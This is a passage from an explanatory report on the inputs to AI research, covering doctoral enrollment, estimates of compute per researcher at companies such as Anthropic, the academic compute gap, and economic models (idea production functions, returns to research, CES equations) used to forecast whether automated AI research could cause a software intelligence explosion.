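The number of doctoral students probably depends more on the number of funded places than on the number of applicants, so a fall in foreign applications would not necessarily reduce it. International applications to doctoral programs in the 63 Taulbee units rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025. Miller and Smith report a 21% fall for autumn 2026, but their figure covers all subjects. In 2025 the departments in the full Taulbee survey received 47,267 doctoral applications and made 5,955 offers, or about eight applications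 for each offer. There are fewer applicants than applications because one person often applies to several departments, but most departments could probably still fill their places after a 21% fall. They might lose some of their best candidates, who have the most offers from other countries.

Master's students may be more sensitive to visa rules. The Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of the fall in master's enrollment, along with fewer new students and the graduation of unusually large classes, but does not estimate how much each contributed. The number of working researchers moving to the United States has recently fallen steeply, which suggests that their migration can change even faster.

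A comparison with China is harder because the standard international data leave it out. Stanford HAI uses OECD figures for doctorates in information and communication technologies, which cover computing in general. The United States awarded the most in 2023, with 2,874, followed by Britain with 1,218 and Germany with 1,004, but this ranking excludes both China and India. The OECD also counts graduates of every nationality in the country where they studied, so even complete data would not show how many stayed to work there.

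A researcher who moves from California to Beijing still counts toward the worldwide stock of researchers, but may get more or less done there because the computing power employers offer varies widely between countries.

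## How much compute each researcher has

No leading AI company publishes how much compute its researchers have for experiments. Forecasters estimate it from three quantities:

compute per researcher = total compute × share spent on experiments ÷ number of researchers

If a company spends $1 billion a year on compute, uses half of it for experiments and has 500 researchers, each researcher has $1 million of compute a year. If the share used for experiments is really a quarter and the company has 1,000 researchers, each has $250,000. Errors in the three quantities multiply, so an estimate can be several times too high or too low even when each input looks reasonable.

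### A worked estimate for Anthropic

Among frontier developers, compute per researcher is currently easiest to estimate for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it disclosed its finances in October 2026 in preparation for an IPO. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

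The next step is to subtract the compute that serves users. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the cost of serving paying customers at $2.38 billion and the cost of free access at no more than $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The company runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides what each activity gets.

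Estimates of compute per researcher must also exclude final training runs. The best evidence on their share of the total is *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Denain and Wu (2026). OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and they attribute only 9.6% of it to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they found shares of 22.6% and 12.3%.

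These percentages are rough. Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' R&D spending from stock-market filings, but calculated the cost of each final run from its number of operations. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and, for most training, that chips ran at 15% to 35% of their peak speed. If the true fraction is half the assumed one, a run costs twice as much. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and without it the company's share drops to about 12%. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

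The last step is to divide the compute by the number of people. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Dividing the first half's compute by 5,300 would include many people who had not yet joined. If the workforce grew by a steady percentage, it was about 3,200 in the middle of that half-year. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which summarises a report by Anthropic, puts the share of technical employees at 56%, down from 61% a year earlier.

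| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| The same, less 10% for final training runs | $1.08 billion | $5.34 billion |
| Employees at mid-period (interpolated) | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Technical employees | 730 | 1,800 |
| Compute per technical employee, at a yearly rate | $3.0 million | $5.9 million |

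At Denain and Wu's prices, $5.9 million a year rents 225 to 450 chips around the clock. Their prices are for Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100. Anthropic also uses chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, so this range is only a rough guide.

The result could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. Some technical employees are engineers who build products, and if only half of technical employees do research, each researcher would have about $12 million. But the $5.34 billion covers more than experiments. If final runs took 22.6% of it, as at MiniMax, and only half of the remainder went to experiments, each technical employee would have about $2.5 million. The average also doesn't show how a company divides its chips among teams. One team preparing a large run may use thousands of chips while another waits for a few dozen.

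The doubling between 2025 and 2026 is more reliable than the figure for either year, because a constant error in the shares would affect both years equally. But it may already be out of date. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a November 2026 comparison by Josh You for Epoch, puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. If the shares had stayed the same as in the first half, each technical employee would have had about $9 million of compute a year by then.

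### Will compute per researcher keep rising?

Anthropic's compute per employee has risen because its compute spending grew about fourfold a year while its workforce grew about 2.7-fold. You found that OpenAI's compute spending grew threefold a year. OpenAI's compute per employee would therefore have risen faster than Anthropic's if its workforce had doubled each year, and would have stayed level if its workforce had tripled.

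The supply of chips limits how long such growth can last. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company's compute can grow faster than that only if the company takes a larger share of the chips. If Anthropic's compute grew only at that rate while it kept hiring at its recent pace, its compute per employee would start to fall.

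AI agents make R&D compute per person harder to interpret. Financial Express reports that employee-directed agents in Anthropic's research teams worked 19 hours for every human hour in August 2026. The $5.93 billion includes the compute that runs those agents, although it supplies research labor rather than experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month. If that continued for long, R&D compute per person could rise steeply without anyone having more compute to test ideas.

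More research compute doesn't necessarily allow more full-scale experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore also consider the ratio of research compute to training compute, which gives the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run. If a company's research compute doubles while the compute needed to train a frontier model quadruples, it can run half as many full-scale experiments as before. How much this matters depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at one-thousandth of full scale were just as informative, the company could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale run.

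### Comparing companies

For most other companies, forecasters have to start from data on chips or media reports instead of audited accounts. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI converts to computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, because it is unclear how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

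Companies also differ in what they count as their own compute. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft use their own chips to sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for this capacity, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026. Counting this capacity as the developer's would overstate its compute for research, since the developer may be unable to move those chips to experiments.

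Comparing spending on compute with spending on staff avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half. That is $3.0 of R&D compute per dollar of staff costs at MiniMax and $2.5 at Z.ai. Anthropic's ratio seems to be similar. It would be about 3 if the monthly cost per employee that Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* also applied to the first half of 2026. If so, Anthropic's researchers may have more compute than MiniMax's mainly because Anthropic spends far more per employee on both compute and staff.

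The longest series comes from Whitfill and Wu, who estimated research compute per employee at four leading companies for various years between 2014 and 2024. They built it to study how easily labor can replace compute. They had no direct data on research compute, so they added up the training compute of each company's models in a given year and took a third of the total. The fraction comes from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

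Denain and Wu's figures imply about nine dollars of other R&D compute for every dollar spent on final runs, nearly 30 times the ratio in the news report. The two ratios may be compatible if the "training" in the news report included many runs besides the final ones. But Whitfill and Wu apply the fraction to the training compute of released models, so their levels are probably much too low. Their growth rates could still be right if the true ratio stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu call this their coarsest variable, and because they use a fixed fraction, the series cannot show a shift from final runs to experiments.

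Their headcounts are uncertain too. Since the end of 2023, media reports have put OpenAI's workforce at about half the number given by market-research firms. Using the lower number would double the estimate of OpenAI's compute per employee.

In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg was trying to recruit researchers with very large pay offers and a promise that Meta's new Superintelligence Labs would have by far the most compute per researcher of any lab. He gave no figure, so the claim is weak evidence of how much compute Meta's researchers had, but better evidence that the people he wanted to hire cared about it. Epoch AI thinks Meta's lab probably did not have the most total compute in 2025, but a small team could still have had the most per researcher.

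### Universities and public programs

University researchers have far less. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers on what hardware they could use, and only about a tenth had access to H100s. The paper also measured how quickly academics could train existing models on more modest hardware. Pythia-1B, a small language model, originally took 64 chips three days to train. With better settings, four chips could train it in 18 days, using 72 chip-days instead of 192.

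This was encouraging for academics who had assumed they couldn't train language models at all, but the gap is still very large. Someone with 225 to 450 chips of the same kind could finish those 72 chip-days in four to eight hours, if the work divided perfectly. A researcher who gets a result the same day can correct a mistake and try again many times before the academic's first run ends.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reports that as the gap in compute between industry and academia widened, teams made up only of academics became less common in compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that can be adapted to many tasks. Academics increasingly worked with open models that companies had trained. The timing fits the view that lack of compute pushed academics out of this work, but companies were also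 hiring many of the people who could do it. More chips would bring back the academics who lacked compute, but not those who had left for industry.

Governments have tried to narrow the gap with shared computers. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on government and company machines. The European Union is building "AI Factories" around its public supercomputers. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's generation. If each user got as many chips as the Anthropic estimate implies, Isambard-AI would have enough for 12 to 24 people.

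But an academic rarely needs hundreds of chips all year. A doctoral student who wants to test one idea might need 200 chips for a week, and Isambard-AI could run more than 1,000 such projects a year. Many people can therefore run an occasional large experiment on a shared machine, although they cannot run one whenever they have an idea, as a company researcher can.

### Does access decide who can innovate?

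Many important methods took little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how many operations the developers of each innovation used and how fast their hardware was. Half of the innovations would still have been possible under either of two limits, the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or the speed of eight H100s.

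A well-equipped university group can get eight H100s, so on this evidence, access to compute did not limit who could make about half of these advances. Some of the others needed much more, and the compute required for innovations that used substantial resources doubled every year. A group that kept the same eight chips would be unable to work on a growing part of the field.

Barnett's method may also underestimate how much compute innovation takes. An estimate based on the experiments in a published paper leaves out the compute used on failed ideas that nobody wrote up. If one idea in twenty works and each takes a week on eight chips to test, a team should expect to use those chips for twenty weeks per success, even though the successful experiment took only one. And even if the inventor needed only eight chips, a company that adopts the idea usually has to test it again at larger scale before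 risking an expensive training run on it.

Catching up to the frontier takes less compute than advancing it, because a follower can skip ideas that others have already tried. Denain and Wu therefore predicted that companies behind the frontier would spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

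*The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser et al., 2023) reports a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that asked more than 400 AI researchers what holds them back. More respondents named talent than compute as important to the success of their projects, as a priority for extra funding and as a limit on which projects they took on. Heavy users of compute worried more about access to it than light users did.

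Such answers are limited because people choose projects to suit their equipment. A researcher with four chips may never seriously consider a project that needs 4,000, and may then report that the main difficulty was finding a good collaborator. The survey is good evidence about the projects researchers were doing, but weaker evidence about what they would do with more compute. It also sampled AI researchers in general, few of whom can have worked on the largest models.

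Conditions have changed since then, at least at the leading companies. Anthropic reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware. Research and customers draw on the same pool, so every chip used for an experiment could have served a paying customer. Meanwhile, AI agents have made labor for routine research tasks much more plentiful. Both changes make it more likely that a company researcher today would name compute as the main limit. At universities, agents may also make it easier to write and debug an experiment than to find the chips to run it on.

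## How much progress additional researchers bring

If researchers always had enough compute, the effect of hiring more of them would depend on how well they can work in parallel and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The idea production function has an exponent for each of these factors, and together the exponents determine how fast software efficiency can grow for a given growth rate in the number of researchers.

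### From hiring to progress

With compute held aside, forecasters usually write research effort as

R = L^λ

where L is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) expresses the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, there is no penalty, and twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month. If λ is 0.6, twice as many get 1.5 times as much done, and ten times as many get 4 times as much done. If λ is 0, additional researchers contribute nothing.

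The penalty applies to work that people do at the same time. A hundred researchers working for one year and ten working for ten years both supply 100 researcher-years. But with λ at 0.6, the large team produces about 16 units of research effort (100^0.6 × 1), and the small team produces about 40 (10^0.6 × 10). The small team takes ten times as long, but its members can learn from more finished work before choosing what to do next. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden make a similar distinction for AI researchers. With their central value of 0.6, running 30 times as many copies multiplies labor by only 7.7, while making every copy think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30.

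Putting L^λ into the equation for the growth rate gives

growth rate of software efficiency = L^λ / S^β

where S is software efficiency and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. (A constant that sets the units is left out.) The growth rate stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. L^λ grows λ times as fast as L, and S^β grows β times as fast as S. So in steady growth, λ × (growth of researchers) equals β × (growth of software efficiency), which means that

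steady growth of software efficiency = λ × (growth of researchers) / β

The formula uses continuously compounded growth rates, which are easiest to count as doublings per year. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, λ/β is 1.5, so if the number of researchers doubles every year, software efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year. If the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, it doubles every 7.3 years, and software efficiency doubles every five years or slightly less. The steady growth rate of software efficiency is about seven times lower in the second case. Other values of λ and β would give the same sevenfold difference, because λ/β multiplies both growth rates.

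### Why the fall takes years

A company that slows its hiring still has the same staff and software at first, so L^λ / S^β and the rate of progress stay the same. Progress slows only as rising software efficiency makes further improvements harder and the staff no longer grows fast enough to compensate. The table starts when researcher growth in the example drops from doubling every year to 10% a year.

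| Time since hiring slowed | Doublings of software efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.50 |
| 1 year | 1.11 |
| 3 years | 0.75 |
| 5 years | 0.59 |
| 10 years | 0.40 |
| Long run | 0.21 |

Progress takes three years to slow to half its original speed, and after ten years it is still about twice its eventual speed. A forecaster who applied the sevenfold slowdown from the first day would predict dates for later milestones that are much too late.

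The ratio λ/β determines the long-run growth rate, but the speed of the decline depends on the size of the two exponents. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5, but progress takes six years to halve instead of three. A forecast for the next decade therefore needs a value for λ itself.

λ is hard to measure. Davidson and Houlden write that they are "not aware of good evidence" about it. *GATE* uses 0.4 by default but 0.14 in one calculation. A 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, covering many estimates from other fields, found fairly strong diminishing returns to additional research input. This supports a value well below 1 but doesn't establish how far below 1 it is for AI.

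### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence that β is above zero is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They reported that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If β were zero, the original number would have been enough.

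Over the roughly four decades that the comparison covers, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, r, and in steady growth it equals λ/β.

Returns look much lower for the American economy as a whole. The usual measure of an economy's technology is total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. It grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15% a year, so r was roughly 0.27.

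One explanation for falling research productivity is that people find the easy ideas first. Another is what economists call the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to them, so they either train for longer or specialise more narrowly. In a 40-year working life, for example, increasing training from 5 years to 10 reduces the time left for research from 35 years to 30. Narrower specialists also need more colleagues to complete the same project.

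The burden of knowledge may have been fairly light in AI so far, since physicists and software engineers have become productive in the field without an AI doctorate. It should be lighter still for AI systems, because every copy of a trained model starts with the same knowledge. But copying a model doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find, so β could still be large when AI systems do the research.

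The economy-wide data are weak evidence that additional researchers raise productivity. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho reanalysed the American data and could not rule out that λ was zero, meaning that the chosen measure of research had no effect on productivity. Research input and productivity had risen together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data gave only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. Anyone who believes that more researchers raised productivity therefore has to believe it mostly for other reasons, though the result doesn't show that research is useless. Erdil and colleagues think the result also strengthens an earlier criticism by Guzey and colleagues, who argued that Bloom's results, especially those for chips, change under other reasonable measures of research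 input.

### Estimates for AI research

Researchers estimate r for AI software by comparing how often efficiency doubled with how often the number of researchers doubled. Erdil and colleagues did this for four kinds of software, using the number of authors in OpenAlex as the research input. Among these, reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, SAT solvers search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best plan under given constraints. The doubling times for authors in the table follow from the simple ratios that Erdil and colleagues report.

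| Area and period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Estimate of r (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

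The ranges are wide because each area had only one figure for efficiency growth. Erdil and colleagues combined that figure with broad initial assumptions about λ and β, so the results partly reflect those assumptions.

The ranges also don't account for the possibility that authors are the wrong thing to count. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted people who wrote papers that OpenAlex labels with both computer vision and deep learning. That number doubled every 13 months, which implies growth of nearly 600-fold in ten years. Deep learning was still a small specialty in 2012, so many of these people were probably vision researchers who switched to it. If the number of people contributing to progress in vision grew by only 20% a year, the simple ratio would be about 5 instead of 1.4.

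Other errors would make r too high. Growth in compute may account for some of the progress credited to researchers. Researchers may also move into an area because it is progressing quickly, so progress would increase the number of researchers as well as the reverse. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate these two effects but did not find a satisfactory one.

Better data exist for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers have recorded its progress since 2013. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. Here they could reject the hypothesis that research input had no effect. But they measured research input by the number of tests the project ran each day, which could rise because more people contributed ideas or because more computers became available. The estimate of λ is therefore only indirect evidence about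 the effect of adding people.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its test volume by 23%, so the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The simple ratio is reliable only when growth is close to steady. In the hiring example above, measuring both growth rates over the first five years after the slowdown would give an r of 6.4 instead of the true value of 1.5, because software would still be benefiting from the earlier growth of the workforce.

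### Why forecasters care whether r is above 1

With human researchers, software efficiency grows steadily whether r is above or below 1, though above 1 it grows faster than the number of researchers. The threshold matters if AI systems do all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S. The growth rate becomes S^λ / S^β, or S^(λ−β). Each improvement therefore makes the next one come sooner if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, while progress slows down if r is below 1.

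Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the next two take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

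Progress could still be fast by today's standards if r were below 1. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Forethought's report puts r at roughly 1 to 4 for recent AI research, and at 0.5 to 2 if the amount of hardware stopped growing. *GATE* uses 1.25. The essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for language models, vision and reinforcement learning, and every range includes values above and below 1.

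Davidson and Houlden adjust the computer vision estimate of 1.4 to reach a median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They first double the estimate to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers, and then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they assume that returns worsen as software approaches its physical limits.

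Most of these adjustments are judgements. The doubling for capability, for example, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 would lower the final estimate to about 1.0, and using 2.5 would raise it to about 1.5. The evidence doesn't show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

The median of 1.2 also applies to AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips, and improvements are counted by how much they increase the AI workforce. For forecasting the effect of additional human researchers on software efficiency while compute keeps growing, the original 1.4, or about 2 with the allowance for later improvements, is a better starting point because it leaves out the adjustments for capability and fixed hardware. With either value, if the number of human researchers grew by 10% a year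 and AI did not add to research labor, software efficiency would eventually grow by only about 14% to 21% a year.

### Can any number of researchers work at once?

All these calculations assume that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and a year's progress would take a little over two hours. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. Trammell's example is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

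He proposes that effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing up and combining their work. His example of this "parallelization technology" is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If current tools allowed at most 10,000 researchers to work productively on a problem, increasing the number to a million would not speed up progress until the tools improved. Under the standard equation with λ at 0.6, the same increase would make progress 16 times as fast.

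Two features of AI research make such a limit likely. First, training runs and experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier results. More chips allow more experiments in parallel, but shortening a single chain of steps takes better technology, such as faster chips. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and fit their improvements together.

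The outcome after AI takes over research depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell describes three cases:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research input grows | It accelerates as in the standard model |
| Faster than the technological frontier advances, but more slowly than research input grows | It still accelerates, but less quickly |
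| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Its growth rate may rise, but does not keep rising |

This changes what a forecaster can conclude from estimates of r. If software efficiency has grown more slowly than research input, software improvements alone will not produce an explosion in either model. If it has grown faster, they will produce one in the standard model, but may or may not in Trammell's.

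Trammell's objection matters much less for forecasts of human hiring. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. The steady-growth formula is therefore still reasonable for a workforce that doubles a few times, but doubtful for millions of AI researchers who appear within a few years.

AI systems that do research may also be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same information and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But identical copies tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr together. Developers could eventually make AI teams more varied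 than human ones. Better research taste could also speed up progress, even if adding more researchers no longer helped.

Trammell thinks hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves, and he proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. They would measure each group's progress over a fixed period to find the size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They would then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes.

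The experiment would have to separate the parallelization penalty from the growing difficulty of the problem. A larger group would probably get further in the same period and so face harder improvements by the end, which would make its additional members look less useful than they were. Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same target would largely avoid this. If ten times as many agents reached the target in a quarter of the time, λ would be about 0.6 over that range. If they took as long as the smaller group, λ would be zero. Each agent would need the same amount of compute in every group, since otherwise a shortage of chips could look like a limit on parallel work.

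## How researchers and compute combine

When a lab hires researchers but buys no chips, each researcher has less compute. This matters little if they can compensate by planning their experiments better, but it matters a great deal if most of their ideas need experiments that the lab no longer has enough compute to run. Forecasters represent these possibilities in the equation they use to combine labor and compute.

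### Cobb-Douglas and CES

Kwa's model for METR uses a Cobb-Douglas equation, the form that Douglas and Verstyuk applied to papers and patents:

R = L^α × C^ζ

R is research output, L is research labor and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) set how strongly output responds to labor and compute, respectively. (In Douglas and Verstyuk's equation, α was the exponent on compute.) In Kwa's model the exponents add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labor's exponent is 12% to 35% of that sum.

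If α = 0.225 and ζ = 0.675, near the middle of those ranges, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 17% (2^0.225 ≈ 1.17) and doubling compute raises it by 60% (2^0.675 ≈ 1.60). To gain 60% from hiring alone, the lab would need eight times as many researchers. Across Kwa's full ranges, doubling the number of researchers adds 7% to 27% and doubling compute adds 43% to 84%.

With these exponents, the effect of a hiring slowdown appears fairly mild. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold and human labor doubles each year until 2029. Without automation, research output would then grow about 2.2-fold a year. If the number of researchers grew by only 10% a year and compute growth stayed the same, output would still grow 1.9-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only research input, which is equivalent to setting α to zero.

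In a Cobb-Douglas equation, every doubling of labor adds the same percentage, however little compute there is to go round. With α at 0.225, a million times as many researchers on the same chips would produce 22 times as much, and there is no ceiling. A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) equation can include one:

R = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and ρ (rho) determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert ρ to the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company that minimizes its costs will use twice as much compute per researcher if σ is 1, four times as much if σ is 2, and about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. Labor and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and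 the equation becomes Cobb-Douglas.

The table shows how research output changes when labor grows and compute stays constant. Output starts at 1, both inputs have equal weight, and there is no parallelization penalty.

| Labor, compared with the start | σ = 2 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
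| 1,000 times | 270 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 250,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The ceiling appears because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows if ρ is negative. This leaves only the compute term, so output cannot exceed a^(1/ρ) × C. If compute grows without limit while labor stays fixed, labor sets the ceiling instead.

With ten times the labor, the equations give results that differ by less than a factor of two, a gap that would be hard to detect in real data, but with a million times the labor the results differ by a factor of more than 40,000. The choice of equation therefore matters most far outside the range that anyone has observed.

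### The AI Futures Model's equation

The AI Futures Model uses a CES equation with two extra exponents:

X = [a × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

X is experiment throughput, or how much experimental work the leading AI project gets done.

L is coding labor, which the model calculates by combining the labor on different coding tasks in another CES equation. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is only about 0.33, so a few tasks that AI can't yet do limit total coding labor.

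The exponent 0.5 on labor is the parallelization penalty, λ. Four times as many coders count as twice as many.

The exponent 0.65 on compute expresses diminishing returns to running more experiments. Ten times the experiment compute counts as about 4.5 times.

The value of ρ makes coding labor and compute slight complements, with σ near 0.87. If the weights are equal (an assumption for illustration), doubling coding labor raises throughput by 19%, doubling compute raises it by 25%, and unlimited coding labor would multiply it by nearly 90. The AI Futures Project is very unsure about this ceiling, and its 90% range for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up progress runs from a factor of about 2 to about 200.

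Because research taste multiplies X, better taste can raise research effort beyond the limit that more coding labor can reach alone. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that further coding automation matters less and less as experiment compute runs short. It adds that a project with a vast amount of labor could move into research that needs less compute, which might speed up progress, but the model leaves this effect out.

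Kwa asked Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project why the model doesn't use Cobb-Douglas, since the project's plausible range for ρ includes zero. Lifland objected that Cobb-Douglas allows infinite progress if compute becomes infinite and labor stays constant. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible, because he thinks developers with unlimited compute could build superintelligence in days or weeks, then use it to discover algorithms that would take people billions of years to find.

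He also replies that the ratio of effective labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in METR's simulations, and hardly changes in those that reach 99% automation around 2034. In the table above, a hundredfold increase in labor gives 10 under Cobb-Douglas and 6 with σ at 0.83, a noticeable but not enormous difference. The choice between the two matters more in the AI Futures Model, where AI can take over all coding, and labor can outgrow compute by much more.

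### What companies' spending suggests

Most values of σ in these models are guesses. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from their data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024, which have 27 observations that each cover one company in one year.

They assumed that each company chose the cheapest combination of staff and research compute for the amount of research it wanted. Then they compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to that price. If compute per employee also rises tenfold, σ is 1. If it rises a hundredfold, σ is 2, and if it only triples, σ is about 0.5.

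Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for two versions of their model. In the "compute" version, the inputs to research are labor and raw compute, and the estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. In the "frontier experiments" version, the inputs are labor and the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments.

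A simplified example shows how the two versions reach opposite answers from the same facts. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of its earlier level, while wages and staff stay the same. Frontier models come to need 100 times as much compute, and the company buys 100 times as much research compute. In the compute version, compute per employee rises a hundredfold in response to a tenfold fall in price, so σ is 2. In the frontier-experiment version, each experiment needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of experiments per employee despite the higher cost, so σ is zero.

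This is roughly what happened at the four companies. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so fast that the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, compute version | σ, frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
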